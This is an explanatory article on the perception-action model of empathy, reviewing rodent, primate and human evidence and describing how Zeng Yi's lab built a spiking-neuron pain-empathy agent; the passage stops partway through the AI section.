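# The perception-action model of empathy and its use in brain-inspired AI

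## What is the perception-action model of empathy?

The perception-action model (PAM) is a theory of how one individual comes to share or understand another's state. According to the model, when an observer attends to someone's pain or joy, the observer's own brain patterns for that state become active and prepare the observer's body to respond. Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed the model in 2002 as an account of empathy in humans and other animals. Zeng Yi's laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has since used it as a design for software agents and robots.

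De Waal, a Dutch-born zoologist at Emory University in Atlanta, was already known for studying power struggles and peacemaking among chimpanzees. Preston is a psychologist at the University of Michigan, whose profile of her lists early work with de Waal on captive primates, then doctoral research at Berkeley on rodents that store food. This range of species matters because the two wanted one explanation that would cover rats, apes and people.

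### The problem in 2002

Preston and de Waal thought that empathy was better documented than explained. Individuals in many species become upset at another's distress and sometimes act to end it, but researchers disagreed about what kind of process this was. In *Empathy*, Preston and de Waal (2002) divided the existing accounts into emotional, cognitive and conditioning views.

The emotional view goes back to the German philosopher Theodor Lipps, who argued in 1903 that seeing an emotional gesture arouses the same emotion in the viewer without any reasoning. On the cognitive view, empathy means imagining oneself in another's place, which most animals and all infants cannot do. On the conditioning view, empathy is a learned association in which an animal that has suffered alongside others comes to treat their cries as a signal that it will soon be in pain itself. This view does not easily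 explain why newborns cry when other babies cry, since they have had little chance to learn the association.

The authors thought the field lacked a mechanism to explain empathy, and that this had led to decades of argument over definitions. They quoted the psychologist Gordon Allport, who had written in 1968 that empathy "remains a riddle in social psychology". They also wanted to distinguish between a behaviour's proximate cause, which is the mechanism that produces it in the moment, and its ultimate cause, which is the reason natural selection favoured it. For example, you may help a neighbour because their pain upsets you (the proximate cause), and people may have evolved to be upset in this way because neighbours return favours (the ultimate cause).

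### The kinds of empathy

The word "empathy" refers to several things. Affective empathy is sharing another's emotion. Its simplest form is emotional contagion, which is catching another's emotion without necessarily distinguishing whose it is, as when one baby's crying makes other babies cry. Cognitive empathy is working out what another feels or thinks by taking that individual's perspective, and it need not involve feeling the same thing.

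Helping is an action, and shared feeling may or may not lead to it. De Waal (2008), in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism*, distinguished sympathetic concern, which is directed at the other's welfare, from personal distress, which makes observers seek relief from their own discomfort. As an example of personal distress, he described how infant rhesus monkeys react when one of them screams after a punishment. The others may embrace it or even pile on top of it, apparently to calm themselves, though an onlooker could easily mistake this for comforting.

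Preston and de Waal accepted these distinctions as useful for sorting behaviour, but they defined empathy by its process rather than its outcome. Their definition covers any case in which attending to a target puts the observer into a state that fits the target's situation better than the observer's own. This very broad definition includes contagion, sympathy and perspective-taking, and it relates all of them to imitation and contagious yawning. In their reply to the 31 commentaries that the journal printed with their article, they suggested the term "empathic processes" for the broad family and were willing to leave "empathy" to its traditional meanings.

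### The definition, part by part

In the perception-action model, when an observer attends to a target's state, the observer's own representations of that state, of the situation and of the target automatically become active. This activity prepares or produces the associated bodily responses, unless something inhibits them. The 2002 paper calls the observer the "subject" and the target the "object".

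An observer who does not pay attention to the target will not respond strongly, and the model predicts that differences in attention account for much of the difference in empathy between people and between situations. "Perception" in this model includes seeing the target, being reminded of them, or imagining the scene, so news of a friend's burglary can start the process even when the friend is absent.

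"Automatically" means by default and without conscious effort, but not uncontrollably. The authors compared it to breathing, which happens by itself, though anyone can speed it up or hold their breath for a while.

In this theory, a representation is a pattern of neural activity that reliably occurs in response to a given stimulus and changes with experience. It is not a symbol or a sentence in the head, and it has no single location in the brain. An earlier unpublished version, Preston and de Waal (2000), in *Empathy*, based the theory on an "emotional link between individuals". The published version relies mainly on representations, which bring memory and learning into what might otherwise look like a reflex.

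The bodily responses are both autonomic, such as a change in heart rate, and somatic, involving the muscles. They may be too weak for anyone, including the observer, to notice. Inhibition comes mainly from the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning and self-control, and partly from the spinal cord, which can block a prepared movement before it reaches the muscles.

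Mirror neurons fire both when an animal acts and when it observes the same act. Other researchers had reported them in macaque monkeys in 1992. Preston and de Waal treated these cells as evidence that perception and action share representations, but denied that mirror neurons alone could produce empathy. Readers often mistake the perception-action model for a theory about these cells.

### A burned hand

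Suppose an observer sees a friend pick up a hot pan, drop it and cry out. The cry and the twisted face activate the observer's own patterns for pain. The pan and the stove activate what the observer knows about burns, including any past ones. Seeing the friend also activates what the observer knows about that person, for instance that they play the piano for a living and tend to make light of injuries. Together these prime a response. The observer's heart rate shifts, their face begins to wince, and their own hand may draw back. Inhibition suppresses most of this response, so an adult may show only a flinch.

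The model covers both responses *with* the target, such as the wince, which matches the target's state, and responses *to* the target, such as fetching cold water.

In this model, the observer does not conclude that his or her own hand is burning because the patterns for observation and first-hand experience overlap without being identical. Shared representations are less active during observation, and the observer's skin and muscles send no matching signals. The observer usually feels little or nothing of the shared state. Buchanan and Preston (2014), in *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations*, explain that observers feel the other's state in salient cases, such as when they wince as a film's hero is hurt. In other cases the activation goes unfelt but still helps the observer recognise the emotion and choose what to do.

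If the person at the stove is a stranger, the observer's patterns for pain and burns are just as available, but the observer has no associations with this particular person and knows nothing about the piano. The model predicts a weaker and less detailed response. It also predicts a slower response when the signs are subtle, because a stranger's discomfort has to be more obvious before the observer notices it.

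Finally, the observer may never have had the injury, say a dislocated shoulder. No stored pattern then fits exactly, but the injured person's face and cry still activate representations of pain in general, and memories of other injuries contribute something. According to *Why help others?* (2023), the overlap between self and other stays abstract unless the observer can draw on memories of a closely similar experience. Under the model, then, empathy is still possible here but poorer. The observer can also reason about what a dislocated shoulder must be like, and may get it right with hardly any shared feeling.

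### Five effects and one consequence

These variations follow a table in the 2002 paper, which gathers studies of rats, monkeys, apes and humans under five findings. Empathy increases with:

- familiarity, the observer's previous experience with the target;
- similarity, the perceived overlap between the two in such things as species, age, sex or personality;
- learning, whether through explicit teaching or not;
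- past experience of the kind of distress in question;
- salience, the strength of the signal, for example how loud or how close it is.

The first four all concern what the observer's representations contain. Years with a friend add associations to the representation of that friend. Similarity works through overlap. Seeing a monkey move its forelimb should activate a person's own representation of the movement more strongly than seeing a rat do so, and seeing a rat should activate it more strongly than seeing a reptile. Familiarity and similarity often occur together, but a person may have much in common with a stranger, and people become attached to dogs. Past experience supplies a representation of the distress itself, linked to its bodily consequences. Teaching can turn a faint response into an act of help, or suppress a response that social rules forbid.

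Salience differs from the other factors because it changes how strongly a representation is activated, not its content. Preston and de Waal expected its effect to rise and then fall as salience increases, and overwhelming distress can leave an observer too upset to help. All five effects were known before the model existed, so the model organises them but did not predict them. Still, one mechanism is simpler than five separate explanations.

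By the same reasoning, Preston and de Waal held that "there is no empathy that is not projection", because an observer has only his or her own representations to work with. Many psychologists would resist this conclusion, since they usually contrast empathy, in which the observer takes on the target's state, with projection, in which the observer wrongly assumes that the target shares his or her own. For Preston and de Waal, empathy is better when the observer's representations resemble the target's more closely or include more about the target. They cite an autistic man who found it much easier to empathise with people who experienced the world as he did. On this view, misreadings are to be expected. For example, a colleague's bad mood primes a bad mood in the observer, who decides that the colleague is angry with him and starts a quarrel over nothing.

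### How it could have evolved

Earlier evolutionary accounts mostly focused on how helping benefits the helper. The two standard explanations are that helping relatives spreads shared genes and that favours are returned. Preston and de Waal treated both as added benefits of a nervous system that had already evolved to link perception to response. In their account, this link was useful for reasons unrelated to kindness, such as ducking a projectile. Using the same representations to perceive and to act also saves storage and processing.

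Group living then favoured animals that matched each other's states. If one animal's alarm alarms the rest, each can spend less time watching for predators and more time feeding. But behaviour alone cannot show whether a species has empathic processes. A school of fish, for example, may scatter together only because each fish keeps a fixed distance from its neighbours, which looks like shared alarm but would not involve the same mechanism.

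Parental care refined the link further. De Waal later gave it the main role, arguing in 2008 that birds and mammals alert to their offspring's needs probably left more descendants than indifferent ones did. The 2002 paper gives the example of a deaf chimpanzee at a zoo. She took a keen interest in her infants but lost one after another because she could not hear their soft cries when she sat on them or held them wrongly.

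The last step in the sequence is the growth of the prefrontal cortex and a longer childhood in which to learn. Better inhibition lets an observer stay calm enough to attend to the target. Working memory lets the observer keep the target's situation in mind, compare possible responses and feel for someone who is absent. In this account, perspective-taking extends the old mechanism.

### From shared state to help

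The model predicts that the observer will share the other's state, at least at the neural level, but not that the observer will do anything useful. Preston and de Waal suggested that helping also depends on how much good the help would do and how it would affect the observer's other goals. They expected observers to put those goals first in mild cases, but to set aside even important goals in serious cases involving someone close to them.

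An observer who expects the drawbacks to outweigh the benefits can simply look away. Because the process starts with attention, this weakens it from the start. Preston and de Waal thought this was the main way people control how much of another's emotion they take on. They proposed a test in which people would see a homeless beggar twice. Those who had suppressed their attention the first time should be slower to identify the beggar the second time. Looking away may not remove the emotion completely. When infants are distracted from their distress, it returns once the distraction ends, and Preston and de Waal speculated that something similar underlies guilt.

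Shared distress can also do harm. A baby's crying may wear a parent down to the point of abuse, and access to another person's state can help someone punish or care for them effectively. De Waal wrote in a 2008 review that perspective-taking without emotional engagement would be "a cold phenomenon" that could lead to torture as easily as to help.

The two works differ in emphasis when they discuss motive. The 2002 paper calls it a mistake to argue over whether an observer helps for the target's sake or to stop an unpleasant signal, because distress cries evolved by being unpleasant to others. This argument concerns ultimate (evolutionary) causes and leaves open what the helper wants at the time. De Waal's distinction between personal distress and sympathetic concern addresses that question.

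### The 2017 restatement

In a 2017 review, de Waal and Preston kept the model's central claim that observers understand a target through their own representations of the target, the state and the situation. *Validating Rat Model of Empathy for Pain* quotes their new definition, which counts as empathy any process that arises because observers understand others "by activating personal, neural and mental representations" of their state. The definition now emphasizes understanding and no longer includes the bodily response.

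The review also arranges the kinds of empathy in layers, like a Russian doll, an image de Waal had used since 2003. Motor mimicry and emotional contagion are at the centre. Concern and consolation surround them, and the outer layer contains perspective-taking and targeted helping, which is help that fits the other's particular need. The perception-action mechanism supports every layer, but de Waal had already said in 2008 that it does not by itself explain the outer ones.

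De Waal and Preston made some of the changes to accommodate new data. By then, brain imaging studies had distinguished emotional from cognitive empathy, and felt pain from observed pain. De Waal and Preston accepted these distinctions and narrowed their claim to say that every form of empathy needs some initial access to the observer's own representations, even if the shared state is incomplete, inaccurate or never felt. Someone who sees a friend burn a hand will not usually feel heat in their own, though such sensations can occur when a task directs attention to the site of the injury.

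The range of species had also widened. In 2002 Preston and de Waal wrote that apes console others, but that searches had failed to find consolation in monkeys. By 2017 they described it as common among mammals, including rodents. This fits somewhat poorly with a strict order of layers. In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen and colleagues (2026) accept the basic mechanism but doubt that the more complex abilities build on it in a single sequence.

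## How well does the evidence support the model?

The perception-action model claims that observers share another individual's state, that they do so using the same neural representations that serve their own states, and that this sharing leads them to help. Each claim needs separate evidence. For example, a rat that freezes when its neighbour squeals may well share the neighbour's fear, but freezing does not help the neighbour or show which neurons are involved.

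### Do observers share the target's state?

In 1964 Jules Masserman and colleagues taught rhesus monkeys to pull two chains for food, one of which delivered twice as much as the other. The experimenters then changed the apparatus so that the chain that gave more food also shocked another monkey in view. Two-thirds of the monkeys came to prefer the chain that gave half as much food but no shock. Of the others, one stopped pulling either chain for 5 days and another for 12, and so went hungry. The effect was stronger in monkeys that had been shocked themselves and in those that knew the victim, as the model would predict.

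The evidence from rats is more mixed. Rice and Gainer (1962) hung a rat in the air by a harness, and a second rat would press a bar to lower it to the floor, then stay close by. When Rice (1964) used electric shocks instead, the observers retreated to the farthest corner and crouched there without moving, rather than pressing the bar that would have ended the shocks. Preston and de Waal suggest that the shocked rat's distress overwhelmed the observers. That fits their view that very strong signals interfere with helping, but it also means that they count both approach and retreat as signs of shared distress. A simpler explanation is that rats may just find squealing unpleasant to hear, since Lavery and Foley (1963) found that they would also press a bar to turn off white noise.

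The ethologist Robert Hinde raised a related problem in his commentary on the 2002 article. A monkey that stops pulling a chain may want to end the other monkey's distress or its own, and the data show only that the distress ended. This barely weakens the claim about shared distress, since a monkey that wants relief must already be upset, but it matters much more for claims about altruism.

*Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* gives reasons to doubt another possibility, that observers copy behaviour without sharing any emotion. Copying normally follows the original closely in time, but rodents that watch a more fearful neighbour freeze more overall without freezing at the same moments. They also do not copy the jumping that shocks cause. This looks more like a shared mood than imitation.

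When people look at a picture of a facial expression, electrodes on their faces pick up small muscle movements that match it. The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Empathy is not in our genes*, treats such automatic matching as ubiquitous in adults, although she disputes where it comes from. In 2002, Preston and de Waal described the best-known version of this result as hard to replicate.

Emotions do not always spread, however. The psychologist Albert Bandura objected in another of the commentaries that the model "predicts vastly more than has ever been observed", since people who caught every emotion around them would be too exhausted to get through the day. He also cited experiments by Lanzetta and Englis (1989) in which observers expected either to cooperate or to compete with someone. The observers reacted to a partner's joy and distress with similar feelings, but a competitor's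 joy distressed them and a competitor's distress calmed them.

Preston and de Waal replied that most of the activation is too weak to feel, and that attention and inhibition limit the rest. This answers the objection about exhaustion, but it is harder to explain why observers felt the opposite of what a competitor felt. Preston and de Waal could argue that observers first register the competitor's joy and then respond to it with a feeling of their own. To show this, researchers would need to record the matching response before the opposite one replaces it.

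Cameron Anderson and Dacher Keltner objected more specifically that people empathise when they want a social bond, so they should respond more to friends than to enemies they know equally well. Preston and de Waal answered that the response depends on how much the observer relies on the target. Their account predicts that observers will pay close attention to enemies as well as allies and will help strangers they temporarily need, so an experiment could distinguish between the two accounts.

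### Does the sharing use the same neural representations?

There was little early evidence from single neurons in people. Hutchison and colleagues (1999) recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that is active during pain. Some of the 2002 commentators cited this work as showing that the same neurons respond to felt and observed pain, but according to *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat’s Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo, Han and colleagues, 2019), it reported one such neuron in one patient.

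Carrillo and colleagues looked for these cells in rats. They implanted electrodes in the cingulate cortex of 17 animals and recorded while each rat watched another receive shocks to the feet. In separate tests, they heated the observer's own paw or tail with a laser, or played a tone that the observer had learned to fear. They could follow 84 neurons through all the tests. Of these, 59 responded more to another rat's shock than to a control shock that hurt neither rat. Twenty-five of the 59 also responded to the laser but not the tone, 11 to the tone but not the laser, and 3 to both.

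A neuron that responds in both situations might still encode something different in each. To test for a common code, Carrillo and colleagues trained an algorithm to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the observer's neurons, then applied it to recordings from the laser test. With no further training, its estimates tracked the strength of the laser fairly well (a correlation of 0.66). An algorithm trained on the laser recordings could not estimate the strength of the other rat's shocks (0.13), except when the researchers used only the 11 neurons that responded to both and had enough data. So some cells in the region seem to share a code for own and observed pain, while others carry strong information about the rat's own pain but little about another rat's.

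The team then silenced the region with muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing. The 6 treated rats froze less when another rat was shocked than 8 rats given salt water, but they froze just as much at the feared tone, so the drug had not simply made them unable to freeze or feel fear. This is better evidence than a recording alone because it shows that the region contributes to the response, but the drug also silenced neighbouring cells, so the result does not show that the mirror neurons themselves contribute. It is also uncertain whether the mirror neurons encode pain in particular. The laser hurt at once, whereas the tone only warned of pain to come, and the tone test took place a day later, when some cells may have drifted away from the electrodes.

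More recent work in mice also supports the model. In *Cortical representations of affective pain shape empathic fear in male mice*, Choi and colleagues (2025) imaged cingulate neurons while mice watched others receive shocks. When the observers froze, this activity resembled their response to the unpleasantness of their own pain more than their response to its sensory side. They also found that cingulate neurons projecting to the periaqueductal gray, a brainstem area involved in defensive behaviour, helped control the freezing.

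Evidence from the human brain comes mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow. Many studies have found that the anterior insula, folded deep inside the brain, and the middle part of the cingulate are active both when people feel pain and when they see it in others. This overlap does not prove a shared code, because the smallest unit in a scan pools the activity of a very large number of neurons. Separate groups of cells for own and observed pain could lie side by side and look identical. Both regions also respond to many things besides pain, so activity in the insula might reflect shared pain, but it might equally reflect a memory of an old injury or the observer's alarm at the sight of blood.

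Researchers have tried to address this by comparing fine-grained patterns of activity within a region. In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) identified one pattern that predicted how much heat pain people felt and another that predicted their response to pictures of injuries. Neither pattern predicted the other experience better than chance. The pattern for observed pain drew largely on regions that people use to think about others' minds, which suggests something closer to cognitive empathy than to shared sensation.

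Other analyses have found patterns of brain activity that do carry over between felt and observed pain. *Imaging empathy and prosocial emotions* (Lamm, Rütgen and Wagner, 2019) reviews results on both sides and attributes part of the conflict to method. The results also seem to depend on what an algorithm learns to distinguish. Algorithms that learn to tell pain from no pain in others can also do so for a person's own pain, but those that learn to tell more pain from less have failed to transfer. The signal shared in the first case could simply indicate that something unpleasant is happening. *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses*, a 2026 imaging study of 54 people, again found similar patterns for felt and observed pain in the insula and cingulate. It also found this similarity for fearful anticipation in the right insula, so the similarity is not specific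 to pain.

A few people report feeling pain when they see someone hurt. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* reports that these experiences involved brain regions for bodily sensation as well as emotional regions such as the insula. This fits the model, which allows for occasional felt sensations, but findings from these people may not show how empathy works in everyone else.

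### What the painkiller experiments add

Since scans only show correlations, Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and colleagues at the University of Vienna tried changing people's own pain. In experiments published in 2015, they gave volunteers an inactive pill described as a strong painkiller. The volunteers felt less pain and reported less empathy for another person's pain. Activity also fell in the brain networks common to both. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors for the body's own opioids, reversed these effects. The results suggest that empathy for pain depends at least partly on the observer's own pain system.

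Even so, a placebo might dull unpleasant feelings in general, as Lamm and colleagues point out. The effect has also been inconsistent. A detailed shared code would imply a reduction specific to bodily sensation, but Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) did not find one in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*. In *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia*, a placebo lowered people's own pain but not their ratings of others' pain, though it slightly reduced how unpleasant they found watching it.

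The Vienna group has continued to test the role of opioids. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) distinguish several levels at which representations could overlap, from general arousal, through whether a feeling is good or bad, to features specific to pain. This distinction seems the most useful way to read the human evidence, which is fairly strong for shared unpleasantness and weak for shared representations specific to pain. The evidence is consistent with the model, which requires only some overlap, but "feeling another's pain" is too literal a description of what most observers do.

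### How much do mirror neurons explain?

Vittorio Gallese and two colleagues at Parma, where the original mirror neuron research took place, argued in 2002 that Preston and de Waal had understated the importance of mirror neurons. They agreed that mirror neurons do not produce empathy by themselves, but argued that if empathy requires a match between perception and action, mirror neurons are the simplest known system that could provide it. Preston and de Waal replied that experiments with emotional material mostly point to brain areas that represent the state of the body, not the motor areas where researchers first found mirror neurons. They suspected that those motor cells matter more for language.

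The dispute resumed after the 2017 restatement of the model. Rizzolatti and Caruana (2017) responded in a letter to the journal, *Some considerations on de Waal and Preston review*. Giacomo Rizzolatti had led the Parma research, and Heyes lists the pair among those who hold that mirror neurons implement empathy. Preston and de Waal replied with *Only the PAM explains the personalized nature of empathy*. A cell that matches a seen grimace to a felt one would respond to anybody's grimace. Such cells therefore do not explain why an observer reacts more to a friend's grimace, or to one whose cause the observer has experienced, whereas stored associations can.

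The rat recordings have since narrowed the disagreement by showing mirror-like cells in a brain region involved in pain, but they don't establish what the cells achieve. Carrillo and colleagues themselves distinguish emotional contagion from empathy proper, which would require the observer to understand that the pain belongs to another animal. Their experiment doesn't show that the rats understood this.

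### Does sharing lead to help?

The best-known animal experiment is by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2011). They shut one rat in a narrow tube and let its cagemate roam around it. The free rats learned to open the tube and came to do so quickly. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* recounts that when a second tube held chocolate, they typically opened both and shared the chocolate. They also kept opening the tube when doing so released the trapped rat into a separate area, which seemed to rule out the desire for a companion as the motive.

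*Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* identifies a flaw in that last test. The rats had already been through the ordinary version, in which opening the door brought them company, so they may have continued from habit. Silberberg and colleagues (2014) therefore started with untrained rats, which took much longer to open the door when it did not lead to contact. Rats that spent more time near the tube opened the door more often, so some openings may have been accidental. In a final test, the door never opened, but the rats kept trying to open it.

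*Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* offers an even simpler explanation, that mice are interested in the restraining device. Rodents may still be concerned for each other, but opening a door is poor evidence of it unless the experiment also measures the rescuer's emotional state.

*Affective mirror and anti-mirror neurons relate to prosocial help in rats* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) links helping to both mirror neurons and anti-mirror neurons. Anti-mirror neurons respond in opposite directions to an animal's own state and to another's, which might help a brain distinguish self from other. But these neurons could also be active in a rat that rescues another because it wants company.

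In experiments with people, researchers can let participants leave instead of helping. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues had female students watch "Elaine", an actress who appeared to be receiving painful electric shocks, and then gave them the chance to take her place. Some students believed that if they did not help, they could leave after two of the ten rounds, while others expected to watch all ten. The experimenters also led half of the students to think Elaine shared their values and interests, which should increase empathy.

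| Share who offered to take the shocks | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar to them | 91% | 82% |

Most students who thought Elaine was unlike them left when they could, as if they wanted relief from their own distress. Those who thought she was similar to them helped even when leaving was easy. Batson took this as evidence of an altruistic motive. However, each group had only 11 students, and leaving a room may not end distress, which Preston and de Waal say can return after an observer looks away. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1997) proposed instead that people help those close to them because they see part of themselves in the other person, so the help is not purely for that person's sake. The experiment also shows that perceived similarity increases helping, but does not show that shared representations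 are the reason, as the perception-action model proposes.

*Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) reports a Vienna experiment in which volunteers could reduce another person's pain through physical effort. The 45 who had responded to a placebo painkiller put in less effort than 45 controls, and they chose to help less often when the help on offer was smallest. How unpleasant they found the other person's pain statistically accounted for the difference. The model predicts this result, but the two groups did not differ reliably in empathy itself, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop in helping.

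Responses other than sharing someone's distress can also lead people to help, and some may work better. Lamm and colleagues describe studies in which training people to share suffering increased their negative feelings, while training them in compassion increased positive feelings and engaged brain regions associated with reward. Some studies find that activity related to sharing predicts helping, and others find that concern or perspective-taking does. Shared distress is probably one of several causes of helping, and whether it leads observers to help or withdraw depends on how they handle it.

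### Is the matching inherited or learned?

Preston and de Waal treat automatic matching as an evolved feature of the nervous system that experience refines, whereas Heyes argues that experience builds it. In her account, people catch an emotion because they have often felt it while seeing or hearing it expressed. For example, a baby hears itself cry while it is distressed, and football fans see others wince when they are disappointed themselves. Parents also imitate their infants' expressions, so the infant sees a smile while feeling happy. Heyes cites observations that infants and caregivers match each other's behaviour about once a minute when face to face, and that the caregiver is the imitator in 79% of cases.

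Even newborns could have learned to cry when they hear crying, because any baby that has cried has already heard its own cry while distressed. In their first three days, infants cry more at another newborn's cry than at equally loud noise, synthetic crying or the cry of a young chimpanzee. Heyes takes this as support for her view that the response is learned. If babies learn it from their own cries, it would make sense for the most similar sound to be the most effective. Claims that newborns imitate faces, also used as evidence for an inborn mechanism, have not held up well. A study of more than 100 infants tested 11 gestures at four ages and found no imitation in newborns.

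Both sides cite an experiment by Russell Church (1959), in which rats pressed a bar less when another rat received shocks. The effect was strongest in rats whose own shocks had coincided with another's, and weaker in those that had received shocks alone. Rats with no experience of shock also responded, but only briefly. Preston and de Waal stress that even these inexperienced rats responded, while Heyes stresses that a robust response requires experience. The electrode study in rats somewhat supports Heyes on this point. Carrillo and colleagues gave their observers shocks beforehand because rats that haven't been shocked do not reliably freeze at another's pain. They suspect that a rat learns to link squeaks with pain by hearing its own. A good test would be their prediction that prior experience with the laser, which hurts but causes no squeaking, would work less well.

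Heyes's argument weakens the model less than her title suggests. She accepts that matching is automatic and widespread, and Preston and de Waal always included learning in what they meant by a representation. Her account also explains the effects of familiarity and similarity that they describe, since animals share most of their emotional moments with companions, and similar animals make similar sounds. She does reject the evolutionary argument that natural selection favoured matching because it made animals better parents and group members. If experience builds the match, as she argues, different experience could weaken or redirect it.

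### Is the theory too broad to test?

In 2002, Hinde objected mainly to the definitions. He wrote that with such a broad notion of empathy and such a flexible notion of perception, "we could explain almost anything". He singled out the phrase "unless inhibited". When one rat helps and another does not, calling the second one inhibited only restates what happened. Gallese and his colleagues added that the model and the brain mechanism shared a name, so it was unclear which of the two a given sentence described.

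Preston and de Waal defended the theory's breadth as deliberate, arguing that a theory of the process could cover every kind of empathy and be used to study how the kinds differ. They also held that the process always occurs to some degree in a normal observer who has perceived another's distress, even if the observer shows little sign of it. Hinde's objection is strongest against this second claim, because an observer's lack of visible response cannot count against the theory unless someone also measures the observer's brain or body.

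The model's proponents suggested an experiment that could produce evidence against it. An actor would appear to be in trouble, and the researchers would vary whether the participant had met the actor before, whether the two were alike, how serious the trouble looked, whether they were partners in a task, and whether the participant was on the way to something important. This would test the proponents' expectation that closeness can outweigh a person's own goals. The researchers would also record attention and bodily responses along with helping. If familiarity and similarity increased helping without changing attention or bodily responses, the model's explanation of one of its central findings would be wrong.

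## How did Zeng Yi's lab build the model into artificial agents?

Researchers studying animals and people have to infer from behaviour and brain recordings whether shared representations lead to helping. In a computer program, they can build in the shared representations and observe what the program does. This can show whether the mechanism is enough to produce helping and what else the designers have to add, although it cannot show how real brains work. Zeng Yi's laboratory has published two such models, one in 2022 and a more elaborate one in 2024.

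### The lab and its software

Zeng directs the Brain-inspired Cognitive AI Lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation in Beijing and is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The lab leads the development of BrainCog, an open-source platform that supplies artificial neurons, learning rules and models of brain regions for other researchers to combine. In *Brain-Cog*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe programs built from these parts that play Flappy Bird and let a humanoid robot play the piano.

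It is unclear whether the empathy code is part of BrainCog. The social cognition section of the BrainCog paper covers robots that identify their own reflections and agents that work out what another agent can see, but not shared emotion. A Chinese description of BrainCog does list empathy among its functions, but Zeng's team does not name the software in either empathy paper. Both empathy models do use a type of neuron that BrainCog supplies, and the second learns from rewards using one of the platform's rules.

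### Spiking neurons and how they learn

Units in an ordinary artificial neural network pass numbers to each other. In a spiking neural network, each unit accumulates input and sends a brief pulse, or spike, when its voltage reaches a threshold, so the timing of the spikes carries information. Both empathy models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage *u* follows this equation:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R × I(t)

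Here *I* is the incoming current, *R* is a resistance and τ determines how quickly the voltage changes. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards its resting value. In the 2022 model, a neuron rests at 0 millivolts, fires at 60 and drops back to 0, and τ is 30 milliseconds. A steady current that would eventually bring the voltage to 120 millivolts makes the neuron fire after about 21 milliseconds, while one that would only bring it to 50 never does.

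Connections between neurons change through spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). A connection becomes stronger when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker when they fire in the opposite order. In the 2022 model, the change in strength for two spikes *d* milliseconds apart is:

- 0.25 × e^(−d/10) if the sender fires first;
- −0.01 × e^(−d/10) if the receiver fires first.

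If the sender fires 5 milliseconds before the receiver, the connection strengthens by 0.25 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.15. It weakens by only about 0.006 if the receiver fires 5 milliseconds before the sender. The effect fades quickly as the gap grows, and at 200 milliseconds the gain is less than a billionth.

### An agent with a kind of pain

In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) objected that most "empathic" software only attaches emotional labels to faces and voices. They wanted an agent that first had its own internal state and then used it to understand others. They cited the perception-action mechanism as the way observers do this.

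The lab modelled only one emotion, pain. Robots have no nerve endings to detect injury, so the lab based its definition of pain on the free energy principle, a theory that brains constantly predict their sensations and try to keep the errors small. Free energy here is the negative logarithm of the joint probability of the agent's sensations and its estimate of its body's state, so an unlikely combination gives a high value. If the errors follow bell curves with a variance of 1, then, ignoring constants, free energy is half the sum of three squared errors. Two are the differences between what the agent sees and feels of its body and what it predicted. The third is the difference between its estimate of its body's state and the state its last action should have produced.

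The experiment took place in a simulated grid world, where only the third error mattered. The agent was a pentagon that moved one square at a time, and each square was 25 units wide. If it hit a dangerous object, the damage disrupted its steering. When the program ordered it to go right, it expected to end up 25 units to the right but went 25 units to the left, so each of its five corners was 50 units from the predicted position. The grid-world formula omits the halving and simply adds the squared errors:

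5 × 50² = 12,500

The program then reduced the free energy to 3,125, the value for an error of one square, because the model only checks whether free energy is above zero. Pain is therefore either on or off. In the run that Feng, Zeng and Lu report, pain began with a collision at step 19 and ended when the agent reached safety at step 82.

They treat this number as a measure of bodily damage, but in the grid world it measures unexpected movement. By this formula, an undamaged agent would be in pain if something pushed it off course, and damage that didn't affect its movement would cause no pain.

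### From its own pain to another's

The pain state activates a spiking network with three modules: 40 neurons for emotion, 50 for motor output and 40 for perception. The agent is green unless it is in pain, when it turns red instead of crying or grimacing.

Feng, Zeng and Lu set the connections between the emotion and motor modules in advance because they consider emotional expressions inherited. These connections run both ways, so pain makes the agent turn red, and motor activity for turning red can activate the neurons for pain. The agent has to learn the connections from perception to the motor module.

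The agent learns the connections from its perception neurons to its motor neurons through its own collisions. When it collides, the first 20 emotion neurons, which represent pain, activate motor neurons that turn the agent red. The agent then sees its own colour, and the first 20 perception neurons fire 200 milliseconds after the motor neurons started. If each neuron fired only once, spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) would barely strengthen the connections because of that delay. But the motor neurons keep firing, so some of their spikes come just after those of the perception neurons, and STDP strengthens the connections.

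After 100 rounds of training, some motor neurons fire both when the agent turns red and when it sees red, which makes them mirror neurons. When another agent turns red, the observer's perception neurons activate its mirror neurons, which activate its own neurons for pain. The agent has learned what red means by seeing itself, much as Heyes thinks babies learn from hearing their own cries.

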